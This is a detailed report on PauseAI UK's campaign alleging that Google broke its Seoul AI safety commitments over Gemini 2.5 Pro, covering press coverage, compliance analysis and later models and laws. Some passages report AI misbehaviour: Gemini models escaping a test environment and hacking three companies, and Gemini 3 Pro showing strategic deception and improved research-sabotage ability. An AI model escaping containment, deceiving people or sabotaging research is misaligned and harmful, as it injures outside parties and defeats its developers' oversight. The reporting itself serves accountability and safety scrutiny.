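Reporters had assembled most of the case against Google before PauseAI took it up. In late March, Transformer had linked the missing report to the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's timeline relies on TechCrunch for Google's explanation of the missing model card and on Fortune for Google's silence about government institutes. PauseAI added a comparison of successive versions of the model card. Its background document links to archived copies from April and early May, which show that Google added the reference to outside testers between those dates.

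Some of the arguments had already appeared in print. In April Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market as quickly as possible and look into its safety later. The Bishop of Oxford made a similar comparison with cars when he signed the letter in August. Wachter blamed competition, saying companies felt more pressure to be first and that safety standards were falling across the industry.

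The campaign contributed to the public record indirectly, in August. Specialist interest had faded after April, and the protest had produced a crowd and some quotations but no new facts about Google. The letter gave TIME a reason to ask Google the old question again, this time on behalf of 60 politicians. Google then disclosed the institute's late access and the names of the three testers, which PauseAI had not discovered itself. Google probably would not have volunteered this information that week without the letter, though another reporter might have obtained it eventually.

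Google had now confirmed that UK AISI took part in the testing, but TIME found that AISI was involved too late to affect the decision to release the model in March. This finding was more damaging than anything in the letter. Neither Nolan's article, published the same day, nor MLex's short summary of 1 September, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), mentions it.

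Searches found no report of the protest or the letter by the BBC, the Guardian, the Telegraph or any other national British outlet, though they may have missed a brief one. The only general British newspaper known to have covered either event is the Islington Tribune, whose readers live near Google DeepMind's office. The lack of prominent coverage is striking for a letter from 63 British parliamentarians to the head of a British-based company.

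The exclusive may be part of the explanation. Newspapers have less reason to cover a letter that an American magazine has already published, and the letter came out on a Friday at the end of Parliament's summer break. The arrangement gave PauseAI UK a better-informed article, but it may have reduced the domestic audience that could have put pressure on ministers.

### Mistakes in the coverage

The most widespread error is the February date that TIME and Nolan give for the Seoul summit, which took place in May. Fortune gave the right month in an April article that Nolan co-wrote, and the MP who questioned the government on 24 June gave the exact date of the commitments, according to Parallel Parliament. The error cannot have come from the letter, which gives only the year. Nolan may have taken the date from TIME, which had the story first. Both articles also give the number of signatories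 as 60 and describe the pledge in very similar terms, so they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, except for Google's statement, which each magazine obtained separately.

Business Insider wrongly dated the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro to April, an error that favours Google. The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the actual launch, but an April launch would mean a delay of at most 15 days.

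Reporters also disagreed about the length of that card, which Kahn and Nolan put at six pages and TIME at eight. They may have used different copies. The difference doesn't affect the dispute, since everyone agrees that the safety section was short.

Fortune's August article contains several smaller errors. Nolan writes that Google first released the model as a "preview", but Google labelled it "experimental", and its defence centred on that word. She dates a remark about the coming technical report to May, although Fortune had published it in April. She also writes that the longer report appeared months after the full version of the model. This overstates the delay, because Google was still releasing previews on 5 June, twelve days before the date on the report.

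In April, Kahn and Nolan had made the opposite mistake. They described a preview available with some limitations through AI Studio and Google Labs, and did not mention that Google had opened the model to all Gemini app users on 29 March. The omission affected how readers would judge one of Kevin Bankston's theories in the same article. He suggested that Google might be holding back its test results until the model reached every user, but it was already available to all of them.

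The MLex summary makes a more serious error by attributing to PauseAI UK the claim that Google released the model "without a safety evaluation". The parliamentarians wrote that no safety evaluation report accompanied the release, which is true. Google has said since 2 April 2025 that it tested the model before release, and no reporter or campaigner has produced evidence that it did not.

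## Whether Google broke the commitments, paragraph by paragraph

PauseAI says Google violated "the spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its first safety report almost a month after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and because the report didn't mention external testing. It also says Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments were involved in the testing, even after reporters asked.

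PauseAI's second charge is much stronger than its first. Google failed to explain the role of outsiders for at least 12 weeks, and the role of governments for five months. Paragraph I is about assessing risks, and nobody has shown that Google released the model without doing so. The late report falls under paragraph VII, which neither of PauseAI's charges covers.

| | The charge | Best case for a breach | Best case against | What is unknown |
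|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paragraph I** | The first report was late and did not mention outside testers | Google has not dated its dangerous-capability tests and may have relied on results for Gemini 2.0 | Google says it tested the model before release, and it had to consider outside results only "as appropriate" | Whether the dangerous-capability tests came before 25 March; whether any outsider had early access |
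| **Paragraph VII and the preamble** | Google released the model without a safety report | A report loses much of its purpose once the public is using the model | The text has no deadline, and Google did publish its results | Why Google waited |
| **Paragraph VIII** | Google did not say whether governments had tested the model | Google could have answered "not yet" and still complied | The text does not ask for names or dates, and Google described its outside testing in June | When UK AISI received the model; whether the American institute ever did |

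### Paragraph I: assessing the risks

PauseAI's reasons don't quite match paragraph I, because they are about what Google published and the paragraph is about what Google assessed. This is presumably why PauseAI referred to the spirit of the paragraph.

The delay is still some evidence for Kevin Bankston's suspicion that Google had not finished its tests. But legal review could also have caused it, or nobody may have made the report a priority.

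Google says it tested the model before release, but it doesn't say which risks the tests covered. According to the text on AGORA, a risk assessment should consider the model's capabilities, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. The five automated comparisons in the first model card fall well short of this because they mostly measured whether the model followed Google's content rules. The dangerous-capability tests under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) come much closer. Google's compliance therefore depends largely on whether it had run at least a first round of those tests by 25 March, and it could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the date of that round.

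If Google had not run the tests, it could still rely on its argument that the results for Gemini 2.0 made a dangerous jump in capability unlikely. Paragraph I prescribes no method, so this might count as an assessment. But it would be a poor one, because the new model had improved so much that Google later decided to run the full set of tests on it.

The case is weaker still on external testing. PauseAI had to correct its protest invitation on this point. The sentence about outside results also sets no deadline. Companies must assess a model before deploying it, but they promise to keep assessing it throughout its life, so Google could consider an outsider's findings in May and stay within the wording.

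It is also unclear whether UK AISI is the kind of outside body the paragraph covers. Google's home government is that of the United States, but UK AISI could still qualify as an independent evaluator, or as one of the "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" if the US government approved of it. The answer matters little, because the text gives these bodies only as examples and lets the company decide when it is appropriate to consider their results.

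In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of wording in the policies that companies wrote after Seoul. They scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be pragmatic when the science is so uncertain, but such wording, like the second half of paragraph I, makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

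The evidence does not establish a breach of paragraph I, but it does not rule one out either, because Google has withheld the date that would help most in deciding.

### Paragraph VII and the preamble: reporting in time

The delay matters most for paragraph VII, which promises public transparency. For 22 days, the public had only Google's word that it had tested the model. The public had to wait 34 days for any results on dangerous capabilities.

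Google's best defence is that the pledge sets no deadline for publication. Taken literally, though, the pledge would let a company publish its report years later, when nobody used the model any more, and still claim to have been transparent. It is hard to believe that anyone who read it in May 2024 understood it that way. The pledge must imply some limit on delay, even if reasonable people would disagree about how long.

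Outsiders can use a safety report to check a company's judgement that a model is safe to release, and customers can use it to learn what to be careful about. The report is much less useful once hundreds of millions of people can already use the model for free, as TIME reported of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Critics who read the April card could still press Google about the versions it released in May and June, but they could no longer influence the decision to release the model in March.

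The exceptions in paragraph VII do little to excuse the delay, because Google published its dangerous-capability results in April without suggesting that they had been too sensitive to publish in March. The preamble's allowance for changes of approach would be a stronger defence if Google had announced such a change before the release. Instead, nine days after the release, Google told TechCrunch that the reason was the model's "experimental" label.

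The preamble's clause on public reporting is easier for Google to satisfy, since Google advertised the model's capabilities from the first day. It published the model's limitations late because these usually go in the model card, which was also late.

In the preamble, the companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices", but this is weak evidence that Google promised to publish safety reports on the day of release. The preamble lists the practices it means, and the list includes public reporting without mentioning timing. TIME notes that GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches had same-day safety reports, which might suggest that this was best practice in 2025. However, OpenAI had missed that standard a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

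Google fell short of paragraph VII in the spring of 2025 on any reading that gives the promise a purpose, though on a strictly literal reading it arguably broke nothing. It had largely made up for the shortfall by the time of the technical report in June.

### Paragraph VIII: explaining who was involved

Google could have complied with paragraph VIII in a single sentence. When Fortune asked about the British and American institutes at the start of April, Google could have answered "not yet", if that was true. That would have been embarrassing but acceptable, because the paragraph includes the words "if at all".

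Google left Fortune's question unanswered, and neither of its April model cards explained the matter. Google never promised to answer journalists, so not answering Fortune would have been harmless if it had given the explanation somewhere else.

The lack of names is a weaker complaint, because paragraph VIII refers to types of outsiders, such as governments, academics and civil society, and how they are involved. Google's June report does fairly well by that standard, since it describes the outside groups' access, methods and pay, and summarises most of what they found. A company that published this much on the day of release could reasonably claim to have kept its promise about those groups without naming them.

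It could not claim the same about governments, the first example the paragraph lists, because the June report refers only in general terms to "a government body".

Google answered on 29 August, 157 days after the release, when it told TIME that UK AISI had received the model. Paragraph VIII uses the word "explain", not "publish", so a statement to a magazine probably counts, though a magazine was an odd place for the explanation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index, covered Gemini 2.5 Pro in an edition that includes models from the autumn of 2025. It used Google's technical report and survey answers for that entry, and recorded that Google did not name its outside testers individually, although Google had already given TIME three of the names.

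Paragraph VIII also covers outside involvement in judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. PauseAI cut this part from its quotation and did not pursue it. Doing so might have been productive, because the FSF leaves so many judgements to Google's own staff.

This is the clearest failure in the dispute, though "explicitly violated" is slightly too strong because the paragraph sets no deadline. Google had promised an explanation, and the text allowed even an unflattering one. Reporters asked for it, and the company took five months to give a partial answer.

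### The argument on LessWrong

Some people who care about AI safety disliked the letter. Zach Stein-Perlman criticised it on the forum LessWrong after TIME's article appeared. He works on AI strategy and governance, and his projects include AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

He doubted that Google had necessarily broken a promise. He pointed out that the clause quoted in the article, about publicly reporting capabilities, doesn't require companies to report at the time of public release. He thought Google might have broken paragraph I instead, depending on what "assess the risks" means and on facts he could not recall. He also thought Meta and xAI were far worse, and that Google was at worst third among the companies in publishing its test results.

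His other objection was that public release is the wrong moment to focus on, partly because most of the risk comes from internal deployment, when a company's own staff use a model. A model could sabotage research, for example, before it was released. This is a good argument about what companies should promise, but it has little to do with whether Google kept its promise. It also applies to some dangers more than others. Google's tests for deceptive alignment and machine learning research concern things that could go wrong inside the company. Its tests for help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons mainly concern what the public might do with the model, and cyber-attacks were the only area where Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold.

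One commenter, who had not yet read PauseAI's background document, argued that the commitment implies a deadline even though it doesn't state one. People who hear a company promise to report a model's capabilities will assume it means in time for the report to be useful, and the obvious time is at release. If the company knows its audience will understand the promise this way, it can't fairly fall back on the literal words later. This is the best reply to the point that the commitment sets no deadline, and it applies equally to paragraph VII.

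Someone else in the discussion preferred a deadline one month after release, because a same-day deadline might lead companies to rush their tests and force safety staff to work on the wrong things. Google's first model card would have met that deadline, but its first dangerous-capability results would have missed it by three days.

A defender of the letter pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's background document and argued that the letter had understated the case. This commenter thought the important news in TIME's article was that UK AISI had not received the model before its release, since early testing is a large part of the institute's purpose. They also thought it fairly safe to assume that no other outside evaluator had received it early.

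That last claim is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Google would have had good reason to mention an early outside test, and it said the outside groups had concentrated on the 6 May version. But the Future of Life Institute records that Google gave at least one outside evaluator three to five weeks of continuous "pre-deployment" access.

It isn't clear which deployment Google meant. According to the same entry, the testers' highest level of access was to the 6 May version. If Google was counting back from that version's release, the access began between 1 and 15 April, when the public already had the March model. If it was counting back from general availability in June, the access began later still. A tester could have had three weeks with the model before 25 March only if Google had handed over an earlier version by 4 March. That is possible, but nothing else in the record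 supports it. The survey answer is a reason not to state the inference as fact, but it falls well short of refuting it.

If either of the later dates is right, Google called a test "pre-deployment" when anyone could already use a version of the model. PauseAI's first demand, that a model should count as deployed once the public can use it, would have ruled out that label.

Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything. He agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, and added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular commitments. His agreement carries some weight because he was sceptical at first and follows the companies closely. But he did not say which paragraph he meant, and he still thought other companies were worse.

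### The White House and Hiroshima pledges

Google had also made two similar promises in 2023, to the Biden administration and under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct.

The White House pledge is the stricter of the two about what a report must contain. The list that Nolan and Kahn quote includes results on dangerous capabilities, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They thought the pledge almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first model card did not satisfy the list, because it had no dangerous-capability results. The pledge was also still in place. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, President Trump did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

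The Hiroshima code adds less, because its clause on public reporting is almost the same as the one in the Seoul preamble. The difference is that it gives a purpose for reporting, which is to ensure "sufficient transparency" and so increase accountability. That supports the argument that a report should arrive in time to be useful. Neither pledge contains a deadline in the passages that reporters quoted, so Google's main defence still applies to both.

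### How other signatories behaved

Google was one of several Seoul signatories that released a prominent model in 2025 with a late, thin or missing safety report. The last column of the table comes from the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Complaint about its safety reporting | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | First report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release | Described their work on Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them |
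| OpenAI | Report on Deep Research 22 days after release; no report on GPT-4.1 | Named nine organisations for GPT-5, including UK AISI and its American counterpart |
| Meta | Short model card for Llama 4 with little detail | Nothing that the index could find for Llama 4 |
| xAI | No report on Grok 4 by 29 August | Said it had commissioned tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers |
| Anthropic | None in the coverage of this dispute | Named UK AISI and Apollo Research for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

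xAI looks worst on timing. It released Grok 4 in July, and according to TIME it still had not published a safety report at the end of August, so it was at least four weeks late and had nothing to show. Google had published a first card, however inadequate, within about three weeks. OpenAI took exactly as long as Google over Deep Research, and like Google it said it had done the tests beforehand.

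Nolan reports that OpenAI defended its claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model by pointing to its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This argument has some support in the Seoul text, though it sounds evasive. Meta did publish a model card for Llama 4, and Nolan describes the card as about as brief as Google's.

Google compares less well on paragraph VIII. OpenAI and Anthropic both named the British institute, with no obvious harm to security or business. OpenAI also let evaluators publish results without its approval once a model was out, provided they had tested the released version. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Google lists no similar right. According to the entry, Google's testers chose their own methods, but Google's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports internally.

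Still, Google does not seem to have cared less about outside testing itself. Its longest period of access for an outside evaluator was longer than OpenAI's, which was between two and three weeks. Google was worse at telling people about the testing. These figures come from the companies' own survey answers, and the GPT-5 and Claude models came out months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison is only approximate. In a September comment article, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) similarly wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testing bodies while civil society worried about Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models.

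### What independent scorecards add

Searches found no independent study that scored Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closest is a study by Wang and colleagues of how well 16 companies kept the White House pledges. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or uses external red-teaming. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They disagreed in about a quarter of cases, which the whole team then settled.

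| Company | Score on the White House pledges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |

Google came third, and Stein-Perlman had ranked it third or better for publishing test results. It satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators. One that it missed, sharing information with government, is very relevant to the present dispute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for that, because both had signed agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models.

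This score can't show whether Google broke its commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues used information available up to 31 December 2024, almost three months before the release. They also relied only on what companies had disclosed themselves, so a zero may mean that a company did something but didn't disclose it. This may be partly why Google lost the point on government, since it had given UK AISI earlier models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that contradicted them, so a company could score well and still break its promise on a particular release.

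More usefully, Wang and colleagues concluded that the pledges were often worded too vaguely to show what would count as compliance, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor it. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence is sufficient and require companies to report on what they have done, for example after six months. The Seoul commitments have both faults. A reporting date and a definition of deployment would have made most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro unnecessary.

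Google published a safety framework before the French summit, keeping the only Seoul promise that had a date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as not having published one, including all three Chinese companies it lists. That leaves twelve, which is also the number of frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. Those eight companies broke a much clearer promise than Google did, and hardly anyone protested.

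Outsiders are unlikely to be able to judge these things much better soon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), external assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks are still limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardised external audits.

### Why PauseAI chose Google

PauseAI would probably have chosen xAI or Meta if it had been looking for the worst offender. Joseph Miller explained the choice of Google by saying it was nearby, but the letter's defender on LessWrong gave more reasons. PauseAI UK had organised the letter and British politicians had signed it, so it made sense to address the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain. Meta and xAI also already had bad reputations for safety, whereas Google's was comparatively good and most people did not know about its lapse.

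These are sensible tactical reasons for a campaign with very little money. A company with a good reputation has more to lose from a complaint, and British parliamentarians have more influence over a laboratory in London than over one in California. But the choice of target is not evidence that Google behaved worse than its competitors. The letter's claim that Google was "among the first to abandon" the Seoul standards is also hard to reconcile with the eight signatories that had not published a framework.

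## Google's later models and the campaign's effect

Google published its safety results much faster after the campaign. It released Gemini 3 Pro, its next major model, in November 2025 and published a safety report the same month. UK AISI had early access to the model. But Google still has no public timetable for its reports, and the Gemini 3 Pro report again does not name the outside groups that tested the model. The improvement is also hard to credit to PauseAI, because new laws in Europe and California were pushing Google to improve too.

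| Model | First public access | Model card | FSF report | UK AISI access before public release | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | First results on 28 April 2025, in the model card | No | Three, on 29 August 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 | Yes, according to Google | Three, but not in the FSF report |
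| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Unknown | No separate report known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Published, date unknown | October 2026 | Yes, by 12 October | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### When a model counts as deployed

PauseAI's first demand was that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google came close to this with version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. The glossary of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines external deployments as releases "to entities outside of Google", from small private trials to general releases. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had no glossary.

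Google's definition is broader than PauseAI's because it includes releases that the public can't use. Google also says it tests a new frontier model against its critical capability levels (CCLs) before the first external deployment. It may skip these tests for "low-risk" deployments, meaning small, private releases to particular groups, if the responsible body inside the company accepts the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have qualified for that exception in March 2025, when Google opened it to all Gemini app users. Under the 2026 rules, Google would have had to finish the tests before 25 March, regardless of the model's "experimental" label.

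However, the definition determines when Google must test a model, while PauseAI's complaint was mostly about when Google reports. Google has not said that it reads the Seoul commitments the same way.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, so its deployment date depends on how deployment is defined. Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September 2026. The first users were members of Google's Fairwind programme, which Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes as a group of governments and trusted partners that need Google's strongest cybersecurity models. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers with a paid subscription. PauseAI would count Argon as deployed on that date, but by Google's own glossary, external deployment began about two weeks earlier, with the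 first Fairwind members.

This is closer to what most people would expect of an experimental release. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google said it would "gather feedback from early testers as we iterate on guardrails" before opening the model more widely. In 2025, Google had also described Gemini 2.5 Pro's release as a way to collect feedback, but that feedback came from the general public.

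### How soon Google published

The second demand, for a timetable, has had no visible effect on Google's policy. Google says in version 3.1's section on disclosures that it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It may also consider telling other organisations. It does not promise to publish a report on each model, and it sets no deadline.

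Even the part about governments applies only in a near-emergency. If a model reached a CCL and Google judged its safeguards adequate, this section would not commit Google to telling anyone.

Google's practice has been better than its policy. The public waited 34 days for the first dangerous-capability results on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The equivalent report on Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 2025, so it appeared at most 12 days after the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to safety on the day of Argon's wide release, two hours after the launch announcement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so it appeared at most 18 days after public access began.

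That report is also far longer than anything Google published in 2025. It has 217 pages, compared with 17 for the May 2025 model card, and covers subjects such as whether the model can tell it is being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to show what they meant. He also accused Google of spin for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

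These complaints differ from those of April 2025, when critics had almost nothing to read. Mowshowitz could disagree with Google's choice of comparisons because Google had published them.

It is less clear what Google published about the models in between. Google DeepMind's page on the FSF, in a copy from April 2026 or later, lists a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro but none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may not have thought 3.1 Pro needed one. Under the framework, a later version of a model gets a full new assessment only if it is more capable in a way that could undermine Google's reasons for calling the earlier version safe. Kevin Bankston raised this problem in 2025.

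Google has also started replacing its models much faster. In its round-up *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, Google calls Gemini 4 Carbon its "most powerful model". According to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026), Google released Carbon on 10 November, and on 18 November it replaced Argon with a new model, Neon, in the Gemini app. Subscribers had been able to choose Argon there for 36 days. A 22-day delay, like the one before the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have taken up more than half of that time, so a timetable would be more useful now than when PauseAI asked for it.

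In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. None of PauseAI's three demands would have helped, because they sought better information about models that people could already use, and these hacks happened during testing. The incident supports Zach Stein-Perlman's objection to the letter, that public release is the wrong moment to focus on.

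### Who tested Gemini 3 Pro

PauseAI's third demand was that Google name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with dates. Google made more progress on this demand, though the names and the findings are in different documents.

The outside groups seem to have tested Gemini 3 Pro early enough to affect its release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says their findings "informed the CCL determination", Google's decision on whether the model had reached a CCL. Google decided that it had not, and approved the model for deployment on that basis. The groups tested an earlier version that Google describes as similar to the final one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had concentrated on a version that came out six weeks after the first public release.

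Google also published more of what the groups found:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The model could save time for people with technical training. It gave less trained users little help and sometimes made them worse off.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** Testers rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels, but found the answers too incomplete to help much.
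- **Cyber-attacks.** The model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks and struggled with hard ones.
- **Society.** In a test with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, the model rarely gave overtly harmful answers.
- **Sabotage.** The model was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps.
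- **Deception.** Testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for harm to society too, but did not disclose those findings. Google also deserves credit for publishing the result on deception, which a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. Its own experts decided that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its situation. As before, Google wrote the summaries and judged how serious the findings were.

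The report does not name the groups that tested the model. It refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several did each test. The only outside tester it names is Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological threats, compared with a control group that had only the internet. That trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the model the report is about.

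A comment on Mowshowitz's blog, apparently by a reader, objected to this. The commenter hoped the testers were reputable and perhaps included government institutes, but saw "nothing to verify that". Publicly named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release and publish their detailed findings later. This is a good answer to the worry that naming testers would delay a launch, because a short confirmation takes very little time.

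Google had published some names elsewhere. In its launch announcement for Gemini 3 on 18 November, it said it had given early access to bodies such as UK AISI and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. William Isaac and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind named the same three companies on 11 December in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025). Both lists end with "and more", so they are incomplete.

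For Gemini 3 Pro, Google met part of the third demand. It named a government body and three testers, but gave no dates and did not say which tester had found what. The finding on deception may be Apollo's.

The evidence that UK AISI had the model before its release is Google's own statement at the launch. Isaac and Larter say only that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models. Still, Google had little reason to invent a claim that the institute could easily have contradicted.

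### Argon and the British testers

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was less guarded about such access than he had been in January. He confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This was twelve days after Google had announced Argon for Fairwind members and a day before the public could use it. The institute therefore had access before deployment in PauseAI's sense. Narayan did not say when its testers received the model, so it is unclear whether they also had access before deployment in Google's sense.

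He also did not say how long the institute would need. If it received Argon only a few days before the wide release, it would have had little time to find a problem, and Google would have had even less time to fix it.

The American government had become a bigger obstacle to British testing than the companies. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to the Indian Express. In a letter that month, UK AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

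Even if Google wanted to give UK AISI every model early, it might hesitate if the US government objected, and a campaign aimed at Google can't do much about that. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but acknowledged the weakness of relying "on someone else's technology".

### Changes to the danger levels

As Google published more results, it also changed the standards it used to judge them. Google DeepMind dates version 3.0 of the framework to 22 September 2025, 24 days after the letter, and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026. The changes affect what readers can learn from a safety report, even one published promptly.

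Four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning about each question. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, it crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself, but later concluded that it had not. The letter was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Deep Think was the more worrying model in this area by Google's own tests.

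Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after version 3.0, did not cross the alert threshold in the same area, even though it did better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA and about as well on a test of virology skills. In between, Google had switched from concentrating on a model's abilities to estimating the extra harm the model might cause in the real world. That is arguably the right thing to estimate, but it is harder to do and leaves more to the judgement of Google's experts. Google said it would keep its safeguards in place as a precaution.

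The trend was clearer in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the key-skills benchmark, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL because it had solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. Google had written the new set because it expected the old one to become too easy. This is good practice, but it also means that Google introduced a harder test just as its model had nearly solved the old one.

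Google also describes its safety margin differently. In May 2025 it set alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. In version 3.1, Google says it sets them "marginally earlier". If a model crosses a threshold, Google may move the threshold, provided it decides that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant. The thresholds themselves may not have changed, but outsiders still can't check.

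Version 3.1 also moves level 1 of deceptive alignment, almost unchanged, from the CCLs to a new, lower category, the tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but not severe. A model at this level does not need the safety case that a CCL requires. However, Google had treated the old CCL as exploratory, with no explicit rule about acceptable risk, and the new category includes such a rule.

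In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level for stealth and the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Under the 2025 categories, all three levels would have been CCLs.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, no law required it to publish a safety report. California now requires one, and the European Union now requires companies to give safety documentation to its regulator.

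The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, classed as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally before placing it on the European market. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. Models already on the market in August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

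California's law, SB 53, is closer to what PauseAI wanted. The state's governor signed it on 29 September 2025, a month after the letter, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

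SB 53 also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to use that exception in March 2025, since it said it was collecting feedback, but it would have struggled to persuade a court that evaluation was its main purpose in giving hundreds of millions of people a free product.

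The Californian law therefore supplies a definition and a deadline, which were PauseAI's first two demands. It only partly covers the third, which includes naming the testers, because a company can comply by describing how far outsiders took part, without naming them or giving dates.

### Whether the campaign made the difference

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK has suggested a connection between the letter and UK AISI's access to Gemini 3 Pro. In his 2026 review, he recalls TIME's discovery that the institute did not have Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, then writes that "notably", Google did provide pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. According to an automatic summary posted below the review, he attributes the access at least partly to the letter. He may well believe that, but he reported only that the access came after the letter.

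The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced Google. Gemini 3 Pro came out 81 days after the letter, and Google knew by then that journalists might ask about the institute. However, there are several other possible explanations for the early access.

One explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, so it may have gone back to its usual practice. This explanation would be stronger if those earlier tests took place before release, but it is unclear whether they did.

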